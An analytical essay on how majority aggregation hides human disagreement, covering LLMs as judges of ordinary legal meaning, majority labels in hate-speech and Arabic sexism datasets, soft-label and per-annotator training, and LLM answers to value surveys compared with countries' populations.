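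Whether such a model is useful to a court depends partly on how well judges do without it. In a study by Martínez that Purushothama and colleagues discuss, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of lay people on 78% of questions from real cases, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can match lay consensus at least as often as courts do. If so, an error in one case in six would not be a reason to prefer a judge's intuition.

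### Changing direction with lay people

Arbel tested whether a model's judgments change when lay people's do. This is hard to test because a model may have memorised the legal textbooks, and if it is given two versions of a story together, it can adjust its answers to look consistent. Arbel therefore presented each version in a separate session. Nothing carries over between sessions, so each one can act as a participant in an experiment who is shown one version at random. Arbel repeated three published studies in this way, with about 10,000 simulated decisions.

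The models' answers shifted in the same direction as lay people's on negligence, consent and hidden fees. When lay people judge whether someone was negligent, they give more weight to what others usually do than to costs and benefits, contrary to the textbooks, and the models' answers followed the same pattern. The models' answers also matched lay people's in treating a lie about the basic nature of a transaction as undermining consent more than other important lies do. Both groups' answers treated hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair, and the models' answers were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of elite legal professionals. This is good evidence that models don't simply repeat the legal texts in their training data.

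Arbel also found that models were better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. They exaggerated some effects and understated others. Such errors can change a court's decision. Suppose that 30% of people think a policy covers one kind of loss and 60% think it covers another. A model that estimates these shares at 55% and 90% ranks the two losses correctly, but it wrongly implies that most people think the first is covered.

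### When speakers split 55 to 45

Suppose 55% of speakers would call Snell's trampoline landscaping and 45% would not. If the ordinary meaning is the majority's reading, the word has an ordinary meaning, and it covers the trampoline. But it is hard to detect. Even Roberts's poll of 100 people would produce a majority for the wrong answer about 13% of the time and a tie about 5% of the time. A randomly chosen speaker would give the majority's answer only 55% of the time, and a model that resembles a single speaker may do little better.

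The majority's reading can also depend on whether the court asks about single words or the whole text. Suppose a policy pays only if the work was "landscaping" and the damage was "accidental". If 60% of people think the first condition is met and 60% think the second is, as few as 20% may think both are. A judge who takes the majority's view of each word would be following a composite respondent, and would order the insurer to pay even if 80% of people think the policy doesn't cover the loss. Asking people or models about the whole policy and the actual loss would avoid this. That is a reason to ask about the trampoline itself, although Newsom came to prefer the general question about the word.

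A court might instead need to know how evenly readers split. American courts commonly interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the company that wrote it, and a word that divides readers 55 to 45 may well be ambiguous. In that case, the near-even split matters more than which side is larger. ChatGPT's yes leaves out the disagreement about the trampoline, while Bard's answer includes it but not how many people are on each side.

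In *Snell*, Newsom suggested asking a model the same question many times and noting how often it agrees. This would reveal how people are split if the model gave each answer as often as they do. GPT-4's scores in the insurance disputes suggest that it doesn't. Where it was certain that a policy did not cover a loss, its answer would have been no every time, although about 30% of people would have said yes.

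The ordinary speaker could also be a legal construct, a standard that judges set and that need not match any real person. Arbel notes that scholars have argued for two centuries over whether the law's "reasonable person" describes real people or an ideal, and the same question arises here. If the ordinary speaker is an ideal, a model's reading isn't wrong just because it matches nobody's. But Newsom's argument from training data is then much weaker, because evidence of how people talk can't by itself settle which standard a court should adopt. The judge has to defend the reading with other reasons, such as that people had fair warning of what the law required.

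Evidence about real speakers would still be useful to that judge. If most people would not say that a robber who only points a gun has "physically restrained" the victim, a court can still decide that the phrase applies, but it should have to explain why. Arbel similarly argues for collecting lay judgments because a court that departs from them then has to justify that choice.

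## Majority labels for hate speech and sexism

Developers of the classifiers that screen online posts for hate speech usually discard disagreement over labels before training begins, so the classifiers can't take it into account the way a judge can after learning that speakers split 55 to 45 over a word.

To build such a classifier, researchers collect posts and ask several annotators, often three to five, to label each one. They keep only the most common label for each post. A network then learns to predict these labels as if one person had given them all. A post that two of three annotators called hateful counts the same as one that all three called hateful.

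The finished set of labels may belong to nobody. Suppose three annotators judge four posts:

| Post | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slur between friends | Hateful | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| A joke about a religion | Offensive | Hateful | Offensive | Offensive |
| A call to ban immigrants | Hateful | Hateful | Offensive | Hateful |
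| A threat against a minority | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |

Each annotator disagrees with the majority on one post, so the full set of majority labels matches no annotator's, as in the three-person vote on three questions. The majority labels still agree with each annotator on three of the four posts, while any two annotators agree with each other on only two.

The composite appears because A and B object to different things. If all three annotators ranked the posts in the same order and differed only in how bad a post must be to count as hateful, the majority labels would be identical to the middle annotator's. In many large datasets, however, different annotators judge different posts, so a label also depends on who judged the post.

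The winning label doesn't always have a majority either. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) describes a dataset of Amharic tweets in which five annotators judged each tweet. If two chose one label and two chose another, the researchers gave priority to "hate", so two votes out of five could be enough to label a tweet as hate.

### How often people agree with the majority label

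*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports how five annotators voted on whether tweets were offensive. They were unanimous on about 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and split three to two on 28%. On average, an annotator therefore agreed with the majority about 83% of the time. The researchers deliberately included many tweets on which their classifiers disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tweets may be higher.

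These figures are inflated because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. If five annotators chose between two labels by tossing a coin, each would match the majority 69% of the time on average. With three annotators, it would be 75%.

Agreement is lower when annotators use a scale. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four datasets with four- or five-point scales, individual annotators disagreed with the majority label 26% to 47% of the time. The rate for hate speech was 35%.

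An average can also hide people whom the majority label represents badly. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared each annotator with the majority using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If an annotator agrees with the majority on a share p of texts and would agree on a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators who labelled texts for disgust, and for about a third of the 1,481 who judged whether texts were positive or negative.

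In the positive-or-negative task, the average kappa was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. An annotator's race is therefore a poor predictor of how well the majority label represents them.

### The line between hateful and offensive

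*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where annotators disagree in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Among the 950 test posts with disagreement, 42.6% had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so all three annotators objected to the post but disagreed on whether it was hate speech.

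The researchers conclude that disagreement concentrates at this boundary. But in the other 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one annotator thought the post was normal. Their statistical test instead shows that annotators disagreed most often about posts whose majority label was "offensive" (67.9%, against 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal posts). "Offensive" is the middle category, so an annotator can depart from it in either direction, and even random mistakes would produce some of this pattern. The Amharic annotators also agreed least often about offensive tweets.

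Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels, one learned the share of annotators who chose each label, and one had a separate output for each of 106 annotators. The researchers scored all three against the majority label.

| | Majority labels | Shares of each label | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
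| Accuracy where annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Average confidence in errors at the hateful/offensive boundary | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The gap widened with each change to the training, though the first increase was negligible. Agreement with the majority on disputed posts was roughly 70% according to the paper's text, but 55% to 58% according to its table of results. The models' accuracy on all posts was about 69%. On disputed posts, another 29% to 31% of predictions matched a minority label, and the remaining 12% to 15% matched none of the three annotators' labels.

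Most of the gap may be impossible to close. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three randomly chosen annotators split two to one, the majority label is "hateful" only 60% of the time. A model that always predicted the whole population's majority view would therefore be marked wrong on 40% of such posts, because the label partly depends on which people were asked. Muhumuza and colleagues likewise conclude that the labels were never reliable on these posts. They recommend replacing the hateful/offensive choice with a graded scale and recruiting annotators from the communities that posts target, though they warn that reading abuse aimed at one's own community is harmful.

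### Did the annotators simply make mistakes?

HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues reasoned that if people disagreed because someone had misread the post, they would tend to highlight different words. For posts at the boundary, the researchers divided the number of words that two annotators had both highlighted by the number that at least one of them had highlighted. If one person marks four words and another marks three of those plus one other, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

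The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs of annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.770). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

This is good evidence that disagreement doesn't usually come from reading different parts of the post. It fits the researchers' view that people draw the line between offensive and hateful in different places. But it can't rule out other kinds of error. If a post contains one obvious slur, a careless annotator may highlight it and then click either label. Someone who never understood the difference between the labels would do the same. Vague instructions could also lead careful people with the same values to choose different labels.

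Experts disagree about similar posts, so carelessness is less plausible as the whole explanation. In *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), a study of online influence operations, three experts judged posts the researchers chose because they were close to the line between divisive and hateful. All three agreed on only 63% of the posts, and the kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.37 to 0.50.

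The best test is to ask the same people again. HateXplain has no repeated judgments, but a more recent dataset does.

### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and a woman, labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. They were unanimous on 65.9% of comments, so on average an annotator agreed with the majority about 89% of the time and with another annotator about 77% of the time.

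Annotators were right on 98.3% of hidden test comments with clear answers. When they saw 96 comments again in a later session, they repeated their own label 93.4% of the time. If this inconsistency were the only cause of disagreement, two annotators would disagree about 7% of the time, but they disagreed 23% of the time. Inconsistency can therefore explain only about a third of the disagreement, although 96 comments is a small sample.

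The Moroccan annotators differed most from one another, labelling between 33% and 55% of comments as sexist. By majority label, 49% of the Moroccan comments were sexist and 35% of the Egyptian ones, a gap of about 15 points. But the three Moroccans differed by 22 points, so three other annotators might have changed the comparison considerably. Each dialect also had its own comments and its own annotators, so we can't tell from the study whether Moroccans and Egyptians judge sexism differently. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have annotators judge comments in the other dialects, which would help separate the effect of the annotators from that of the comments.

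They also compared two small Arabic models, trained on the majority labels, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which received the annotators' definition of sexism and some labelled examples. All three models' labels differed from the majority label on 30% to 45% of disputed comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. On each disputed comment, one annotator in three also differed from the majority label.

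GPT-5.6 Terra called 14% to 49% more comments sexist than the majority did. Even an excess of 14% would put it above the strictest annotator in every dialect on the test comments, so averaging these annotators could not produce that result. Many of its mistakes were on comments about religion, such as one saying that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. It alone called 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice sexist, and all three annotators had called 23 of those not sexist. The small models had similar overall scores but instead missed sexism that contained no obvious insult, such as a statement that a wife's duty is to obey.

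Models can also make the opposite error and flag too few posts. In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged only about one in five of the posts that most of the experts considered hostile.

Lai and colleagues call a model's prediction a "ghost prediction" when no annotator chose that label. In their tests of four small open models, the two larger ones were more confident in their ghost predictions. The number of ghost predictions depends partly on the number of annotators, since a fourth annotator might choose a label that the first three rejected. In their dataset with about 32 annotators per comment, people used 92% of the available labels on average, so few labels were left that could count as ghost predictions.

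### Keeping the disagreement in training

Researchers who think disagreement among annotators contains information about people, and isn't just noise, call their approach perspectivism. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that majority voting discriminates against marginalized groups by overwriting their judgments. Perspectivists want datasets to keep every annotator's label and have developed several ways to train models on these labels.

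The simplest alternative to majority labels is soft labels, which are the shares of annotators who chose each label. If two of three annotators call a post hateful, the target is ⅔ hateful and ⅓ not. The penalty is cross-entropy, as in pretraining. It equals −Σ p ln q for human shares p and model probabilities q, so the best answer is again a mixture of the annotators' views. Majority labels exaggerate the more common view. If two thirds of people consider a post hateful, the majority of three random annotators will label it hateful 74% of the time, and the majority of a large panel will do so almost always.

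Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, tested soft labels on hate speech, abuse, irony and political stance. On all four tasks, the models' probabilities came closer to the shares of annotators who chose each label. For hate speech, soft labels raised one model's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, from 47.8 to 71.0. But the model that scored 47.8 had an accuracy of 91.5%, and calling every post harmless would produce exactly that score at that accuracy, so the baseline had learned almost nothing. On the abuse data, soft labels lowered one model's score from 61.2 to 49.0.

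When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained their small models on all three dialects together, soft labels brought the predictions 11 to 13 percentage points closer to the annotators' shares on disputed comments but moved them 4 to 5 points further away on unanimous ones. The soft labels made predictions less extreme in general but did little to help the models distinguish disputed comments from unanimous ones.

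Soft labels also don't record who disagreed. If the only annotator from the targeted group is always outvoted two to one, the soft labels are the same as if a different annotator dissented each time. To keep this information, researchers can give the network one output per annotator. All the outputs share the layers that process the text, but each learns only from one annotator's labels.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) compared a model of individual annotators with a model that ignored who was judging. The model of individuals was 22% better at predicting each annotator's ratings, 33% better at predicting how much annotators would disagree, and 22% better at predicting the combined ratings of people in the group a text targeted.

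In the HateXplain experiment, by contrast, Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the 106 outputs into one answer and compared it with the majority label. As they acknowledge, averaging can erase the minority views the outputs have learned, so this is a poor test of whether the method preserves them. Some outputs also learned from as few as 50 posts. Bazaid and Zubiaga's three outputs per dialect learned from thousands of labels in total, but their predictions were mostly the same and didn't reliably identify the disputed comments. This kind of model also has no output for a user whose labels weren't in its training data.

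### Clusters of like-minded annotators

Some datasets have thousands of annotators, too many to train a good output for each. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups annotators who tend to agree. The distance between two annotators is 1 − kappa, calculated on the posts they both labelled. If they agree on 80% of those posts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. A standard clustering program then sorts the annotators into groups, usually three. Each group's label for a post is its majority vote, and the network learns one output per group.

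On hate speech data in 13 languages, models trained on majority labels had an average macro-F1 of 61.2, compared with 73.9 for the best of the new methods. Much of this gain comes from Zulu and English, where the majority-label model scored 21.0 and 47.4, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. Without these two languages, the average gain falls from 12.7 points to 6.3.

Clustering itself accounts for little of the improvement. In seven of the languages, the same three or four people labelled everything, so each person was their own cluster. In the six where the researchers formed clusters, the clustered outputs averaged 72.1 and separate outputs for each annotator averaged 71.5, though the separate outputs did better in three.

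The savings are clearer for methods that train a whole model per annotator. At 2.24 gigabytes each, eleven models take up about 25 gigabytes and three take up less than 7.

Belay and colleagues also took a vote among the groups and scored the final answers against the majority label. Their results show that learning from separate groups can help predict the majority view, but not that it preserves other views. A majority vote within a group can also hide differences. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes how members of the same community differ over slurs that some of them have reclaimed.

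### One decision per post

A platform has to either keep a post up or take it down, even when annotators disagree about it. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) notes that when a classifier has to enforce a single policy, annotators should have similar views, low agreement is a warning sign, and a majority vote is desirable. On this view, the solution to disagreement is better annotation rules. For *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), for example, the researchers wrote decision rules and tie-breaks so that coders would apply a shared reading to disputed boundary cases instead of their own.

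This is reasonable when annotators are enforcing a rule, just as a referee's opinion of the offside rule shouldn't affect the call. Disagreement is then a sign that someone has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. But somebody still has to decide what counts as hate speech or sexism, and agreement among annotators can't show that users would have decided the same way.

A platform can also keep the disagreement and still make one decision. Suppose it thinks that leaving up a sexist comment does twice as much harm to each person who finds it sexist as removing it does to each person who doesn't. It should then remove any comment that more than a third of people find sexist. Majority labels fix the cut-off at one half before anyone has considered these costs. The choice matters a great deal in the Arabic data. A platform that removed only comments all three annotators called sexist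 would remove 24% of them, majority rule would remove 42%, and removing everything that even one annotator called sexist would take out 58%. (The researchers deliberately collected many likely sexist comments, so the shares on YouTube as a whole would be much lower.)

Another option is to send disputed posts to human moderators. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests a system that asks GPT-5.4 Nano about each post five times and uses differences between its explanations as a sign that people would disagree. Such a system has to recognise disputed posts before anyone has labelled them, which Bazaid and Zubiaga's models did poorly. Given one disputed and one unanimous comment, their best model ranked the disputed one as more uncertain 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program that counted words reached up to 60%, and GPT-5.6 Terra did little or no better.

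## Value surveys that place models outside every country

GPT-5.6 Terra labeled more comments sexist than the strictest annotator did, but each dialect had only three annotators, and a fourth might have been stricter. Value surveys allow a much larger test. The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981, and its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 66 countries. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and check whether its answers resemble those of any country.

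### How a model answers a questionnaire

Researchers usually put each question and its possible answers into a prompt. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, asked models whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. The prompt listed the two options and ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with its choice.

Researchers commonly label the options A and B and read off the model's probabilities for the two letters. Suppose A means "I trust others", and the model gives "A" 30% and "B" 10%, with the rest going to other words. The researchers divide each figure by the 40% total to get 75% and 25%. They then compare these figures with the shares of people who gave each answer, as if the model were a population in which 75% trust others.

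In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) showed that models' survey answers can be misleading. They gave 43 models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey on matters such as sex, health insurance and income. The models' answers depended heavily on how the options were ordered and labelled, and many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could change the population GPT-2 appeared to represent from mostly one sex to mostly the other.

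To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled the order of the answer choices many times and averaged the results. A model that always picks A will then seem to choose every answer equally often. The pretrained models' averaged answers were spread almost perfectly evenly across the choices on every question. Models with post-training varied more from question to question, but all 43 models were still closer on average to uniform guessing than to the population of the United States or of any single state. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform guessing on only 6 of the 25 questions.

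Questions about sex and income don't apply to a model, but the researchers found a related pattern in opinion surveys, where models seemed to agree most with whichever groups had the most evenly split answers. Earlier work had concluded that pretrained models best represent Americans who are poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. In the surveys it used, these groups' answers were the most evenly split, so a model that picked every answer equally often would also have seemed to represent them.

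### 106 models and 95,000 people

These models are now old, and recent ones give much more definite answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 106 models in *Do LLMs Have Values?* The newest of these, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, already have successors. Each model answered 242 World Values Survey questions in 625 imagined situations, about 150,000 queries per model. The situations combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy.

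The researchers converted the answers into scores for ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to you) and stimulation (seeking novelty and excitement). Five language models decided by majority vote which questions counted towards which values. Surprisingly, all five assigned a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which Schwartz's theory treats as opposing tendencies. Odd assignments make the value labels less trustworthy, but they don't by themselves create a difference between models and people, because the same assignments apply to both.

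About 95,000 survey respondents supplied the human scores. The researchers described each country by the average and spread of its people's scores, and each model by the average and spread of its scores across the 625 situations. They compared these using the Gaussian 2-Wasserstein distance, whose square is the squared distance between the two averages plus a term for the difference in spread. If the ten scores vary independently, that term is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations. For example, with a single score, two groups with averages of 0.5 and 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1 have a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, so they are about 0.22 apart.

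Most models were farther from their nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other (0.484). About 92% of the squared gap came from the difference in averages. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less across situations than people did in the least varied country.

### Why an average can't be outside its own range

Suppose a model blended the countries' averages, giving country i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. If μᵢ is the list of a country's ten average scores, the difference between the blend and country j is

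Σ wᵢμᵢ − μⱼ = Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μⱼ).

The right side is a weighted average of the differences between countries, so it can't be longer than the largest of them. No weighting, even one that strongly favours English-speaking countries, can put the blend more than 0.484 from any country. If a model is at a distance of 1 from its nearest country and 92% of the squared gap comes from the averages, its average is √0.92, or about 0.96, from that country's, which is too far for it to be a blend of these countries.

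A mixture of countries would have the same average as the blend but more spread. Its variance is the weighted average of the countries' variances plus the variance between their averages, so it varies at least as much as the least varied country. A model outside the range of countries therefore fits neither an average of the countries nor a mixture of them.

But this argument only rules out averages of whole countries, and a country's score is already an average of very different people. Suppose half the people in one country score 0.2 on some value and half score 0.8, for an average of 0.5. In a second country, 60% score 0.2 and 40% score 0.8, for an average of 0.44. A model that had learned only from the high scorers would score 0.8, far above both averages, yet it would match half the people in the first country.

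This may be part of what happened. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the respondents into five types, most of the commercial models were closest to the rarest type, which made up 10.5% of respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The centre of this group is 0.691 from the global human average. Several models are closer to that average, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.608, while GPT-5 is farther away at 0.974.

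A model can also fall outside the range of countries by giving majority answers. Suppose that on every question, 70% of people in every country choose the top of the scale, which scores 1, and 30% choose the bottom, which scores 0. Every country then averages 0.7 on all ten values. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 1 on all ten, so its distance from every country is √(10 × 0.3²), or 0.95, even though it agrees with 70% of people on each question. Real answers are less lopsided, and many of these differences would cancel out when answers are averaged into a value. Still, the example produces a distance similar to those of many commercial models using only answers that people commonly give. Scoring a composite respondent made of each country's most common answers would show how much of the gap this explains.

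### Comparing situations with people

The finding about spread is weaker than the one about averages because it compares a model's answers across different situations with the answers of different people in a country. One person's answers across 625 imagined situations would probably also vary less than a whole population's, so the result doesn't show that the models lack human diversity.

Even a single person could look displaced on this measure. Someone who always gave the same answers would have no spread, so their squared distance from a population would be their squared distance from its average plus the population's variance, V. Across all respondents, the squared distance from the average also averages V, so the total averages 2V, the same as the average squared distance between two random people. Zhang and colleagues report an average distance between people of 0.527. By their measure,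 a typical respondent would therefore be about 0.53 or more from the world's population, farther than the two most different countries are from each other.

For such a person, however, the difference in averages would account for only half of the squared distance, compared with 92% for the models. Comparing one respondent with many therefore explains little of the gap for the most distant models, though it could matter for those near the threshold.

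The situations the models had to imagine may also have changed their average scores. Survey respondents didn't have to imagine economic pressure or a threat to their community, and the researchers found that strong pressure lowered the models' scores for achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Giving people the same situations would make the comparison fairer.

A more basic problem is that the article prints different formulas for scoring people and models. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the relevant questions, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The formula for models adds the answers where agreement supports the value and subtracts those where agreement counts against it. Suppose two questions bear on tradition, one for and one against, and someone scores 0.8 on both. The first formula gives 0.8 and the second gives 0. If the researchers applied the formulas as printed,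 models and people could get different scores for the same answers. A uniform shift can't fully explain the gap, however, because the models are at very different distances from people.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is also hard to believe. Its distance from the global average is 1.505, which means a typical gap of 0.48 per scale across ten scales that run from 0 to 1. If people average near the middle, Gemini must be close to one end of almost every scale. The exact distances are therefore less reliable than the finding that models' averages tend to differ from people's.

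### Is post-training the cause?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' concentrated values directly to current alignment practices, which aim to make models stable and controllable. They also suggest an earlier cause in pretraining, which forces a model to compress a huge amount of text into general rules. Their tables contain little evidence that post-training moved the models' values away from people's.

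The tables compare 24 pairs of Qwen and Llama models, with and without post-training, and give each model's distance from people on a two-dimensional map of the ten scores. Post-training moved 13 models farther from people and 11 closer. The average distance rose only from about 3.9 to 4.5. GPT-2, a 2019 model without post-training, was 3.1 to 4.8 from people, depending on its size, and GPT-5 was 3.9. Such maps distort distances, so small differences mean little, but the pretrained models were clearly not in the middle of the human answers even before post-training.

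The pretrained models tested by Zhang and colleagues may fall outside every country largely because of the questionnaire's format, so their positions don't show that pretraining gave them inhuman values. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that pretrained models respond mostly to the order and labels of the answers, and the article by Zhang and colleagues doesn't mention shuffling the answers. A model that chooses evenly among the options scores near the middle of every scale, which may be far from any country if people everywhere care a great deal about family or security.

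*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites other studies which found that pretrained models match the distribution of human survey answers more closely than post-trained models do. *SimBench* (2025) reports that pretrained models do best on questions where people disagree, while post-trained models do worst on those questions. Guessing would also produce the pretrained models' pattern, because evenly spread guesses fit a divided population better than a united one.

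The evidence that post-training reduces variety is stronger. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that repeated answers from a post-trained model collapse to a single response. In every model family they could compare, post-trained models reproduced the human distribution less well than their pretrained versions, and the gap grew with each stage of post-training. Yet the same models could describe the distribution accurately when asked for it in a single query.

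Models also retain knowledge about differences between countries. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared 43 countries and found that those a model represents with similar internal numbers tend to have similar survey answers, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.54. An assistant can therefore give nearly the same answer every time even though the model behind it still distinguishes Nigeria from New Zealand.

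### Preferences between written answers

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reviews evidence that rewording questions and answer options can change a model's answers considerably. Earlier comparisons also can't detect a composite respondent because, as the paper points out, they ignore how a person's answers to different questions relate to each other.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares the written responses of 21 models, rather than their answers to multiple-choice questions, with the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers placed responses on two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression.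 People preferred widely different responses, even within the United States, but all 21 models leaned towards the secular-rational and self-expressive ends.

A preference for the letter A can't explain a lean in written text, so this result supports the view that models share a narrow set of values. It doesn't support the claim that those values are outside the human range, because some people preferred the kind of response the models write. The study measured what people like to read, which may differ from what they would write.

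### Pride, guilt and the wrong direction

Norms about expressing emotion provide another test, because they differ between cultures in a specific direction. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used a study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express emotions that tie people to others, such as friendly feelings and guilt, more strongly than emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. European Americans showed the reverse pattern.

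The researchers told six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer each question 190 times as a person from one of these cultures. For both cultures, all six gave higher ratings to the connecting emotions. In five of the six, the simulated European Americans also expressed these emotions more strongly than the simulated Latin Americans, the opposite of what people reported. Blending the two groups' answers would make the groups look more alike, but it would reverse their order only if a model drew on the wrong group more than half the time.

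The average correlation was 0.72 between two models' ratings and 0.47 between a model's ratings and people's. If each model reproduced the human pattern with its own independent errors, two models would correlate at only about 0.22 (0.47 × 0.47). So the models must share something that isn't in the human ratings. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may reward a warm, positive tone.

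The models also used less of the scale. The researchers measured this by calculating how many equally popular ratings would give the same entropy, a standard measure of how spread out answers are. For Americans, the figure was 4.94 for people and 2.79 for models, out of a possible 6. Raising the temperature made little difference for most models. It made Qwen's answers more varied, but they fitted the human pattern less well.

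Part of the mismatch came from how the researchers prompted the models. They gave the Latin American prompts in Spanish, as in the human study, but all six models matched the human answers more closely when the prompts were in English. When the models had to choose between two emotions, five still chose the connecting emotion more often for European Americans, and only Gemini switched to the human pattern.

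### Matching a country without flattening it

Developers can train a model on survey answers to bring it closer to people, but the model can score better on the usual measures of success by giving less varied answers. As with the audiobook readers, a model that always gives the most common answer matches more people than one that gives each answer as often as people do.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. The models then answered as other people from the same countries, based on details such as their age, sex and education. Training made the models' answers more accurate by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But on the same scale, the average difference between simulated people from different countries fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 points before training to below 11. The average difference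 between real people from different countries was 37.9 points.

On some questions, the trained models mostly gave the most common human answer, but on others they gave one in between. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people said "somewhat", 26.9% "not very much" and 15.4% "not at all". Nearly all the trained models said "not very much" every time. If we number the four answers from 1 ("completely") to 4 ("not at all"), the human average is about 2.5, very slightly closer to "not very much" than to "somewhat". The models' answer is therefore the best single guess by squared error, although the median and the majority answer are both "somewhat". The study's accuracy score uses the size of the error rather than its square, so "somewhat" would have scored higher, and optimizing for that score can't explain the models' answer.

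This study measured differences between countries. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) examines the spread of answers and finds that general post-training removes about half of it while barely improving accuracy. Further training on survey answers improves accuracy but reduces the spread again. Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations kept 70% to 87% of their spread, while Nigeria kept 11%.

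The loss may be avoidable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures variety by how often two random answers to a question are the same. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the four models matched about 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from the human groups they were imitating. Fine-tuning on small sets of human answers sometimes made the mismatch with human variety worse, but larger sets brought all four models closer to it. *Aligned but Flattened* used only 280 people's answers for training, so its results may partly reflect the small sample.

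Matching a country more closely isn't always desirable. Zhou and colleagues found that models whose answers were less like those of Western, rich and democratic countries were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights principles, such as agreeing that a husband should always know where his wife is. Other language models judged which answers violated the principles, though a manual check found those judgments 91% accurate. A developer may deliberately keep a model from giving an answer that many people give, and the resulting difference is not a failure to learn what those people think.

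### Answering as a subgroup

A developer can tell a model whose values to use instead of choosing one set for everyone. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with survey answers from 2,012 people in Singapore. They defined 98 subgroups by one or two of these traits: sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They then asked models to answer as a typical member of each subgroup, such as a Chinese Buddhist.

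GPT-4.1 gave the subgroup's most common answer 57.4% of the time. On 49 of the 214 questions, every subgroup had the same most common answer, so those questions barely test whether a model can tell the groups apart. Other questions divided the groups sharply, such as one about how worried people were about a war involving their country. Women over 35 were mostly very worried, while men of every age most often said "not much".

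Training on some subgroups' answers improved accuracy on unseen combinations, such as age with religion, by an average of 17.4%. Before training, the models were better at imitating young people, men, Chinese people and Christians. Training widened the gaps between subgroups on measures that account for the size of each error.

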